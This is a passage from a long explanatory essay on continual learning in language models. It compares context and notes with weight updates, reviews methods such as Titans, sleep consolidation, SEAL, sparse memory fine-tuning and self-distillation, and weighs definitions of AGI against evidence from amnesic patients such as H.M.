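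Both studies gave the model access to all the relevant facts, but in practice the alternative to training is often a summary. A results table on the aggregator site Wizwand, *Knowledge retention on Knowledge retention personalization benchmark (test)*, lists scores of 90% for full context, 80% for a trained LoRA adapter and 37% for compaction to a sixth of the text's original length. The adapter scored slightly higher than full context on general facts and much lower on procedures. The table doesn't describe the questions or the training, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the strongest alternative to an adapter is the original text, which eventually becomes too long for the context window.

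### What the comparisons leave out

The sequences are short compared with a job. The longest in Continual Learning Bench has 120 hands of poker, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer. Short sequences favour keeping the full history in context, since most or all of it still fits. In *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), which used streams of up to 700 documents, the system that relied on its context window failed once the relevant document had dropped out of the window.

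Most of the controlled tests also measure knowledge of facts. ParallelEvents can show whether a model has connected a typhoon to a flood, but Patel's complaint was about picking good clips, a skill he can't reduce to facts. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to testing such a skill. It gives agents a series of machine-learning research tasks, each with a fixed budget, and measures how earlier work affects where they start, what they try and how well they finish. It too studies what agents carry over, but it doesn't compare notes with training.

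Few of these studies give both routes the same amount of computing. Training costs roughly three times as much per token as reading. If training takes D tokens and the alternative is to read C tokens of context for every question, the costs are equal after

questions = 3D / C

Zheng and colleagues trained on about 56,000 examples for 542 facts, including general material added to limit forgetting. At 300 tokens each, that is about 17 million tokens, while the facts alone might take up 11,000 tokens of context. On those assumptions, training uses less computation than supplying the facts in context only after about 4,600 questions. The break-even point comes later if the provider caches the context or if the work of writing the examples is counted. The benchmark had 1,314 questions. A firm that consults the same facts all day would soon pass the break-even point, but the analyst's format rule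 might never be used often enough to reach it.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

A decisive test needs a job in which people improve for months and can't fully explain how. Patel's clip selection would work. The test should include perhaps twenty editors with different tastes, so that the result doesn't depend on one person. Each editor's past decisions and comments would form a sequence several times longer than the model's context window.

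For each editor, the researchers would start with four identical copies of a strong open-weight model. The first keeps no memory and serves as the baseline. The second has frozen weights but can freely use its context, notes, skill files and scripts. The third trains an adapter every night on its own experience but keeps no notes, and the fourth combines the second copy's tools with the third's nightly training. All except the baseline get the same total amount of computing, including computing for training, rereading and writing notes. Beforehand, all four practise the job with other editors, and the copies that keep notes also practise writing them. Otherwise the test would repeat the problem with Synapse, where only one side had practised.

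Every month the researchers would test all the copies on new episodes, and the editor would choose between their clips without knowing which copy had picked each one. The researchers would also ask the copies for exact details from old episodes, ask questions that connect several of those episodes, and check how quickly each copy adapts when the editor changes a rule.

The trend over six months would matter more than the final scores. If the frozen copy's clips keep improving as fast as the training copies' clips, context and notes are enough for this kind of skill, and it would be hard to argue that simpler office work needs more. If the frozen copy levels off after the first month or two while the others keep improving, the notes aren't conveying something in the experience. If the copy that trains nightly does better on clips but worse on details, a result similar to that of ParallelEvents,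 that would favour the combination that Dorovatas and colleagues propose. Adding a copy that keeps notes but trains only once a month would show whether learning has to be continuous or whether periodic retraining for each user is enough.

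## Whether weights can be updated without damage

In the experiment just described, a copy that trains every night would undergo about 180 rounds of weight updates in six months. If each round erased 1% of the older abilities it still had, the model would end with only 16% of them. If each erased 0.1%, it would keep 84%. A method that looks nearly harmless after one update can therefore do serious damage over many, so the number of updates in a test matters as much as the result.

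### A memory that changes as the model reads

One way to protect a network is to confine updates to a separate part. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) added a small neural network to a language model and let only that network's weights change during use. The small network stores older text, while recent text is handled by attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier parts of the context.

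For each token, the model produces a key and a value, much as it would for the key-value cache. The memory network tries to predict the value from the key. Its error gives a gradient, which shows how its weights would have to change to predict better. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise", because it is large when a token doesn't fit what the memory already holds. The update is

S ← ηS − θ × gradient

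M ← (1 − α)M + S

M stands for the memory's weights and S for the change to them. θ is the step size, η controls how much of the previous change carries over, and α controls how fast old content fades. The model sets all three separately for each token.

The carry-over matters when important words come just after surprising ones. Suppose a log contains the line "The transfer failed because the file arrived after midnight." The failure is surprising, and the carry-over makes the memory store the reason after it more strongly too. The fading frees up room in the memory. When the researchers removed one component at a time, removing the fading hurt performance the most.

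They trained models with between 170 million and 760 million weights from scratch. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of common-sense tests, against 48.6% for an ordinary transformer. In one test of finding a single item in 16,000 tokens of text, the best version succeeded 95% of the time, while three rival designs with compressed memories never did. Other researchers have had trouble checking such results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

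Forgetting between sessions hardly arises here, because the weight changes don't normally last that long. According to *ATLAS* (2025), which develops the same idea, learning typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the system clears the memory. A Titans model updates some of its weights, but when they are reset this way, it is closer to a compact context window than to a continual learner. A provider could save each user's memory network between sessions, but these experiments don't show how well it would work after months of reading.

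### Blocks that update at different rates

In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every token, while the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design called Hope, which adds memory between these two extremes. Each block in its chain collects gradients for a set number of tokens and then updates its weights.

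If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, the fast block changes ten times for each change in the slow one. The fast block can learn the analyst's new rule quickly, but later text may overwrite it. The slow block may still hold the rule then, and Behrouz and colleagues say the model can partly recover forgotten knowledge this way. Developers can start the blocks from an existing model's weights, and a very small step size keeps the blocks close to those weights.

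The best-known test of Hope uses Manchu and Kalamang, the two languages that an ordinary model could not keep apart in its context. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it in *Language Models Need Sleep*. The models studied either one language or both in turn, with a test on each afterwards, and had to translate phrases into English. The score compares strings of characters in the model's translation with those in a correct one.

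As before, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains in the second condition. Hope kept much more. Its version with three stages of consolidation came close to its single-language scores, while versions with fewer stages kept less. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, did even worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages. This is good evidence that changing weights at several rates can reduce forgetting, but the experiment tested a series of only two languages.

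Behrouz and colleagues also tested Hope on sorting texts into categories that arrive over time, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Hope was more accurate than in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation on all three datasets. In tests with long documents, accuracy fell when they made the slowest block update more often, which suggests that a slow store is useful only if it updates rarely.

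Updating a model's blocks at different rates postpones forgetting but doesn't prevent it. If three blocks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, all three change together at token 100,000, and information can disappear from all of them at once. The number of weights also stays the same however much the model has to store. Behrouz and colleagues propose addressing both problems with a period of "sleep", during which the model takes in little or no new data.

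### Consolidation during sleep

Sleep begins when a fast block is due to update. The system computes the block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet, so it has two versions of the model. The teacher is the current model, with everything the fast block has learned. The student has the fast block's new weights and a small set of additional weights, called an expert, in the next slower block.

The system then trains the student to behave like the teacher, a process called distillation. Only the new expert changes during this training, so it can't overwrite the slower block's existing weights. Once the student's behavior is close enough to the teacher's, the system applies the fast block's update, activates the new expert and clears any experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block. This transfers the fast block's knowledge to the slower block, which is next in the chain.

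The student gets two kinds of training signal. One compares its probabilities for each next token with the teacher's, partly on text that the student wrote itself. Behrouz and colleagues found that this gave the student the knowledge without teaching it to use it well. They therefore added an exercise in which the student continues a text that the teacher wrote. The reward depends partly on whether the meaning matches and partly on the wording:

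wording reward = 1 − (number of edits needed / length of the longer text)

If it takes 20 edits to turn the student's 100 tokens into the teacher's, the reward is 0.8. The reward is zero if the similarity is below a minimum.

An expert adds few weights. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, an expert with rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights. New weights should also help plasticity, for much the same reason that resetting units helped in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. But the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to. In practice, the developer reserves the extra weights in advance and switches them on as needed, so a system that kept learning for years would eventually use them up.

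Consolidation also improved reasoning somewhat. Qwen3-8B, an open model, went from 73.8% to 79.2% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 76.4%. Without the additional weights, the sleep method reached 78.2%. These tests show that a model can learn from the procedure, but they don't measure whether it forgot anything.

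### Training on text the model wrote itself

The second phase of sleep, "dreaming", builds on an earlier method called SEAL. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger and colleagues had a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and write its own training text about it, such as a list of what follows from the facts. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on this text and asked the copy questions without showing it the passage. If the copy did better than before fine-tuning, they rewarded the model for writing that text. Over many rounds the model got better at writing material it could learn from.

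This addresses the weakness that Lampinen and colleagues found in plain fine-tuning, which stores a statement without its implications. But it does nothing about forgetting, because the reward depends only on the current passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. It didn't collapse completely, but the series was short.

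Behrouz and colleagues changed how the model writes its training text. While it writes, each layer also uses a randomly chosen expert, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones for variety. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each text and rewards the model for the texts that led to an improvement, as SEAL does.

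They compared the methods on questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading test, with the passages removed:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the self-written text, which SEAL already had. The full method beats SEAL by two or three points, measured on 974 questions in the larger test. On a set of visual puzzles, a model with a billion weights solved 80% with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but the test used only eight puzzles, drawn from a set from which the researchers had removed those too hard for the model.

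They argue that consolidating first makes repeated dreaming safer. Their main experiments support this only indirectly, because none of them repeats both steps, as a model that sleeps every night would have to. The tests in which a model learns several things in sequence used only consolidation, and the tests of dreaming used one passage or a single training run.

### Changing only a few memory slots

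In an ordinary model, old and new knowledge share nearly all the weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces this sharing by replacing one of a model's 22 feed-forward blocks with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token reads only a few dozen.

Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general tasks. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely uses. Search engines use the same kind of formula to find the distinctive words in a document:

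score = (slot's share of all reads in this batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of general text in a comparison set, here 1,000, and b is the number in which the model reads the slot. Suppose a slot accounts for 5% of the reads in the new batch but is read in all 1,000 comparison batches. Its score is 0.05 × log(1) = 0. Another slot accounts for 1% of the reads but is read in nine comparison batches, so its score is 0.01 × log(100.1), or about 0.046. Training updates the second slot but not the first.

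In the main experiment, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. For each fact, Lin and colleagues filled a training batch with paraphrases and changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots. They then measured how much worse the model had become at NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions unrelated to the training:

| Method | Drop in score on NaturalQuestions |
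|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. It also forgot less in a second experiment, where the models learned from 1,824 excerpts of Wikipedia articles, one after another.

The percentages are relative to a low starting score of about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, because the model is small. The methods also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, but this explains only some, not most, of the gap. When Lin and colleagues trained LoRA with the simpler optimizer that suited their own sparse method, it forgot less but also learned less. At its best, LoRA scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with above 0.7 for the sparse method, and its NaturalQuestions score still fell to 0.09.

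A later attempt with a different model had less impressive results. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory slots to an existing model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. Its accuracy on such questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its scores on two measures of general ability changed by about a point or less. LoRA and full fine-tuning improved exam accuracy more but did more damage to general ability.

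This makes the forgetting figures harder to interpret, because a method can always forget less by learning less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Dan Biderman (Engram) and others, found that trade-off when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Lin and colleagues' result is stronger than Gupta and colleagues' because Lin's team compared forgetting at a similar level of learning. Their model had memory slots from the start of its training, which may have helped.

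The pool could also fill up. Lin and colleagues estimate that a fact is typically spread over 100 to 500 slots. If each fact needed 500 slots of its own, 2,000 facts would fill a million slots. Facts can share slots, so the real limit is probably higher, but the experiment stopped at 1,000 facts. It also tested only facts, which a firm could keep in a database instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next step is harder tasks, such as agents that get better at coding with experience.

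### Staying close to the original model

The methods so far restrict which weights change. Another approach lets all of them change but keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on new tasks with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less. The experiments included a language model with 3 billion weights and a model that controls a robot arm.

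Their explanation is that most tasks have several good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the model's existing behaviour. They measured how far a model had moved with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

distance = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the original model gives to an answer, q is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. They measured it on inputs from the new task, so a developer can use it without any old data.

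One of their experiments used images of digits, with any even digit accepted as the answer for an even one. Suppose the image shows a 4 and the original model is torn between 4 and 7. With invented probabilities, training might change it as follows:

| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After copying the label "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| 0 | 10% | 16% | 92% |
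| 7 | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Distance from original | 0 | 0.64 | 1.96 |

Both trained models are right 96% of the time, but the supervised model ends up three times as far from where it started as the reinforcement learning model does. Supervised training makes the model learn a label it would rarely have produced. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and strengthens the correct ones, so the answers 4 and 0 both become more likely, in proportion to their starting probabilities.

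This distance predicted forgetting well across training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed correct labels that were as close as possible to the original model's own answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from keeping the model close to the original, which can also be done without rewards.

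This complements elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes in individual weights rather than in behaviour. But small changes in behaviour can still add up over 180 rounds. Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed occasionally, since otherwise there is no successful behaviour to strengthen. It needs a reward too, which the finance assistant seldom gets.

Self-distillation removes the need for a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used one model as both teacher and student, giving only the teacher an example of good work in its context window. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its probabilities at each step towards the teacher's. This taught new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning did, with much less forgetting. One model also learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier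 ones.

For the finance team, the teacher would be the assistant with Monday's corrections still in its context, and the student would be the same assistant on Tuesday, without them. Training would transfer the corrected behavior from the context to the weights. The result depends on how well the teacher uses the corrections. If it applies them too broadly and puts euros into lunch invitations, the student will learn to do the same.

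### What Cursor's updates show

Cursor's retraining of Composer on users' reactions is the main public example of repeated updates in a commercial product. Because each cycle takes only about five hours, the model mostly learns from its own recent output. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, this should limit forgetting, because training strengthens what the model already sometimes does.

About 34 such rounds fit in a week, so this may be a longer series of updates than in any laboratory test with language models. Cursor can reject a harmful update if its regression checks catch the harm, but the two gains it has published don't show whether Composer has become worse at tasks that users rarely request.

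This is best described as very frequent periodic retraining. It shows that a company can update a useful model many times without obviously breaking it, at least when the work stays within one field and each round has billions of tokens to train on.

### Editing weights without training

The model mentioned near the start edited its own weights without any training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B its own graded answers to maths problems and a programming environment where it could read and change its weights. The model had to choose every change by reasoning. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit.

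Initially, many of the model's answers ran out of tokens before they were finished. In one, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. In the most successful of eight sessions, the model added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. According to its own explanation, this made those layers discard old information faster. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, and accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 points. The model had become better at finishing its answers, but had probably not learned any new mathematics.

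The model submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions, with gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the smallest of these could be due to chance. It made no change in the other five, so the average gain was about 1.4 points per session.

Before each submission, the software tested the edit on 256 problems that the model hadn't used. The edits that later gained 0.5 and 6.6 points both scored 2.5 points in this check. A check this small can catch a disastrous edit, but it can't reliably distinguish a useful edit from one that does almost nothing. A provider that tested nightly updates this way would have the same difficulty.

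Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests, and withdrew the changes at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with size. They may be right, but they report only one session for each of the smaller models.

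Researchers tested whether a 27-billion-weight model could repair a copy of itself after they overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise. The damaged copy got no problems right. The model found the damaged matrix by looking for unusually large weights, limited their size, and raised accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged original. Although it identified the right matrix, it also made unnecessary changes to 19 others, which lowered accuracy by about 22 points from the 55% that repairing the damaged matrix alone would have achieved.

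In the study by Fan and colleagues, each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. They report that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, but this depends on the order in which the sessions happened to run. If the best session had come first, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%, then risen to 61.3%. A continual learner would start each session from the result of the previous one and have to keep earlier gains while adding new ones. Fan and colleagues suggest this as future work.

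A person can read and undo a direct edit such as "add 0.5 to this setting in 48 layers", unlike the millions of small changes that training makes. So far, direct editing has corrected a fault in how the model works, but nobody has used it to teach a model a firm's rules or an editor's taste.

### Retention, plasticity and generalization

| Method | Largest model | Longest series in the main tests | What happened to older abilities |
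|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million weights | One long text at a time | Not measured across sessions |
| Hope with consolidation | 8 billion | Two languages, or categories in turn | Mostly kept |
| SEAL | 7 billion | A short series of passages | Gradual decline |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts or 1,824 pieces of text | 11% drop after the facts |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Several skills | Little or no decline |
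| Composer | Commercial model | Repeated rounds of about five hours | No detailed figures |
| Direct editing | 27 billion | One edit at a time | Edits to the undamaged model tested on maths only |

The evidence is strongest for retention. Several methods that work in quite different ways forget much less than ordinary fine-tuning, and in Lin and colleagues' comparison, forgetting less did not mean learning less. A language model's weights can therefore be updated without catastrophic forgetting. But the laboratory evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and there is no public measure of what the model lost in the one commercial case.

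These experiments barely test plasticity, because their streams are too short to reveal its loss. In Dohare and colleagues' image experiments, the loss took up to 2,000 tasks to become severe. Lin and colleagues' 1,000 batches contain at most about 4 million tokens. Under Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula, a model the size of Lin and colleagues' would start to decline after about 2.2 trillion tokens, roughly half a million times as many. That formula describes training on broad text in several languages, so it may not apply to narrow updates, but a test this short can't settle the matter. The methods that add or reserve capacity also have a limit, which nobody has reached.

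The generalization shown so far is mostly modest. Models answered questions about facts they had read as statements, translated new phrases, or solved new problems of a familiar type. Composer improved on new requests from users, which are closer to real work, but this took an enormous amount of data. The finance assistant would need to learn a rule from two or three corrections and apply it in the right places. An editor's assistant would need to learn a skill that neither the editor nor the model can put into words. No published result combines that kind of learning with good retention over hundreds of updates.

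For now, a firm that wants nightly training would be safer training an adapter, which it can remove, than changing the main weights. Further training could still damage what the adapter had learned the week before.

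## Whether general intelligence requires lasting learning

A developer could skip nightly training and its risks if a frozen model can become generally intelligent without it. People who disagree about this often make different claims in similar words. Some include learning in the definition of "general intelligence", so a system that can't learn isn't an AGI however well it works. Others claim that without lasting learning no system will match people across the full range of their work, whatever one calls it. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that the lack of lasting learning is a major bottleneck. A third view, close to Nathan Lambert's, is that lasting learning is useful but new releases, long contexts and notes can substitute for it.

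Choosing a definition of general intelligence settles only whether the term includes lasting learning. Whether machines need lasting learning to match people, and whether something else can replace it, are empirical questions.

### Definitions by learning

An early description of artificial general intelligence (AGI) included the ability to learn. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell and colleagues quote a passage from the book that describes such systems as able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. In 2015 Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, described AGI as AI that isn't specialized and can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can.

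Neither definition specifies how long the learning must last. On Monday, the finance team's assistant learned a report format that it hadn't known at release, but it had lost the format by Tuesday. On Monday afternoon it met both definitions, at least for one small task.

The most developed definition of this kind comes from François Chollet, who also created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. A developer can "buy" skill at any known task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data, and the result may be useless at anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his measure is

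credit = value of the task × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the task that the system has before it starts learning, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Suppose two assistants learn to write a new kind of report, a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.3, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.2 units of experience and the second needs 0.5, the first gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0.5, although their reports are equally good.

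Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond the training examples. Chollet takes the shortest program that would handle future cases well enough and asks what fraction of it one would still have to write, given the shortest program that fits the examples. If the program for the firm's future reports is 100 bits long, and deriving it from the program that fits last year's reports takes 30 bits, the difficulty is 30/100 = 0.3. If next year's reports are just like last year's, the difficulty is zero, and the system gets no credit for handling them.

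A frozen language model is hard to place in this scheme. Chollet separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of its abilities at a task. In one of his examples, a training algorithm is the intelligent system, and the game-playing network it produces is only a skill program. On that reading, a released language model is a product of intelligence, and the learning happened at the developer's data centre.

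But Chollet defines an intelligent system as anything with an internal state that it updates after feedback and uses to produce new skills. If the text in the context window counts as part of that state, a frozen model qualifies when it reads a correction and then does better. He also lets the system start each new task with a blank state to keep the mathematics simple, though he says the scheme could be extended to lifelong learning. So even this definition, as written, does not require learning to last beyond the task.

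*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. An elderly physicist who learns slowly but solves problems nobody else can is a difficult case for Chollet's definition. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

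### Definitions by performance

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, an earlier framework from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define AGI by what a system can do. They rate its performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" at least the 90th. In September 2023, they placed ChatGPT at "Emerging", one level below Competent.

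"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition should concern capabilities and not processes, yet it also calls the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. These positions are compatible if learning can itself be tested as a capability. A tester can give the system an unfamiliar task, let it practise and see whether it improves, without asking where the improvement is stored. A model that improves only within its context window would pass this test, but it would fail if the tester checked a month later whether the improvement had lasted.

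Economic definitions don't mention learning. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under such a definition, lasting learning matters only as far as the work requires it. It can matter when a job is long. In a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million over several months. A system that couldn't learn from its first failed product would probably do badly, although it could keep a record of the failure in its notes.

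### One frozen system under several definitions

A hypothetical model has frozen weights and keeps no notes. It does better than most skilled adults on most mental tasks that take up to two days. It can learn an unfamiliar game or file format within a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

| Definition | Is it an AGI? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel's early wording | Yes, if learning within a session counts |
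| Chollet | No yes-or-no answer; its score depends on whether the context is part of the system |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, probably at the Competent level or above |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if most valuable work consists of such tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because it scores zero for memory storage |

The system is the same in every row. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar comparison for the claim that today's AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based purely on task performance supported the claim. Chollet's approach, the DeepMind levels and the test based on human abilities did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence of AI replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and scored them, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual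 verdicts may be out of date. Even if they are, better models won't end this dispute, because the definitions reflect different views of what matters.

Saying that AGI requires continual learning "by definition" isn't very informative, because a definition can include the requirement or leave it out. If AGI is supposed to mark the point at which machines can do what people do, the more important question is how much people can do without lasting learning. A few people with severe memory impairments have provided evidence on that.

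### Patient H.M.

Henry Molaison (H.M.) had severe epilepsy. In September 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation made his seizures less disabling but left him unable to form lasting memories of new events. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes an examination 19 months later. Molaison gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, when he was 29. He had just talked to another doctor but denied that anyone had spoken to him.

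His IQ was 112, compared with 104 shortly before the operation. Examiners tested him extensively and found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But his memory quotient was 67, on a scale where 100 is average. When they asked him to learn pairs of unrelated words, he got none of the hard ones and didn't improve with practice. His IQ stayed about the same over the decades. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives it as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

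Another patient in the same series, a doctor with schizophrenia, had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 70. He drew a dog and an elephant and half an hour later didn't recognize the drawings as his own. After six weeks in the hospital, he thought he had arrived the night before. By contrast, a woman whose operation spared the hippocampus had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 125. This suggests that damage to the hippocampal region caused the memory loss, rather than brain surgery or psychosis in general.

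Most people would call H.M. generally intelligent even after his 1953 surgery, which left him unable to form most new lasting memories. His case suggests that general intelligence can survive the loss of most lasting learning. A definition that excludes him describes a complete human mind, which is a reasonable target for AI but requires more than general intelligence does.

H.M. had 27 years of ordinary learning before his operation in 1953, which gave him his vocabulary, his arithmetic and his knowledge of how people behave. His case therefore doesn't show that intelligence can arise without learning, but nobody in the debate about language models thinks it can. A model also learns an enormous amount before its developer freezes it, so H.M. after the operation is a fair comparison for a model after release, at least for test scores. The comparison fails if training on text gives a model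 less than 27 years of living gave H.M., which is roughly what Byrnes argues.

H.M. also kept more of his ability to learn than the comparison suggests. He could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, and he could still acquire motor skills. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* describes how he built up a mental map of his house by walking from room to room every day. He learned both through repetition, without remembering the occasions. A frozen model without notes, by contrast, retains nothing from one session to the next.

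### Children who grew up with amnesia

People who lose the same kind of memory in childhood can't rely on decades of earlier learning. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. One was injured at birth and the others at ages four and nine. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a review of such research, gives their hippocampal size as 43% to 61% of normal. All three had severe trouble remembering everyday events, but they went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were average or a little below.

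Later work found the same pattern in more people. In 2001, Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin reported on 11 patients, partly to test whether early damage of this kind would hold back mental development in general, and found that it didn't, whatever the age at injury. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes a group of 18 with an average IQ of 95 and an average memory quotient of 61. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 200 would score below 61. The group's working memory, reading and number skills were all in the normal range.

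These children are weaker evidence than H.M. that intelligence doesn't need lasting learning, because they learned a great deal that lasted. They lost most of their episodic memory (memory for particular events) but largely kept their semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings). Jon, the best-known patient, once climbed 171 steps out of an underground station because the lift was broken. When he reached the laboratory, he said that he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had forgotten the climb of a few minutes earlier, but he had learned his usual routine and retained it.

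Researchers dispute how normal this learning is. In one experiment, Jon recalled much less than the comparison group after watching old newsreels once. Elward and Vargha-Khadem point out that healthy people can also draw on their memory of learning something, so patients can't be expected to match them. People who suffer similar injuries as adults do worse. P.S., a woman injured at 40, kept her old vocabulary but had trouble with words that came into use and people who became famous after her injury. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganize itself in a way that an adult brain can't.

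So there is no known case of a person who became intelligent without lasting learning, and it is hard to see how there could be one. A child who retained nothing would never learn to speak. But the childhood cases show that a mind can develop fairly normally with very poor memory for single events, as long as it can slowly absorb what recurs. Training a language model is also a form of slow absorption, and the trained model, like Jon, is weak at remembering things that happen once.

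### What the patients could not do

IQ tests last an hour or two and their questions don't require any memory of the previous week, so they are bad at detecting how amnesia affects a person's life. Children with developmental amnesia lose their belongings, fail to deliver messages and can't give a reliable account of their day. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that they don't become as independent as their peers and rely heavily on family and teachers.

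*Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes the clearest case for the question of performance. A 24-year-old man was studying for a PhD when inflammation of the brain damaged both his hippocampi. Afterwards his verbal IQ was 116, and his language, perception and executive functions (planning and self-control) were normal. But more than two years later his memory was still impaired, and he had had to give up the doctorate. He was still intelligent enough for a PhD by ordinary tests, but a PhD takes years and depends on remembering earlier work.

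H.M.'s seizures had kept him from working before his operation, so one can't attribute his later dependence entirely to amnesia. One of Scoville and Milner's patients with a milder memory defect supported herself as a domestic worker. The patients' brain damage may also have impaired more than memory. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* says that their other abilities "initially seemed" intact, and suggests that memory is less separate from the rest of thinking than early researchers believed.

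Even so, the human evidence suggests that a mind can be generally intelligent without forming new lasting memories, but that it would fail at many jobs that take months. The PhD student's failure doesn't settle whether a machine would fail too, because a model can read the whole record of a project in seconds, which no patient could do with his notebooks.

### What frozen models have achieved

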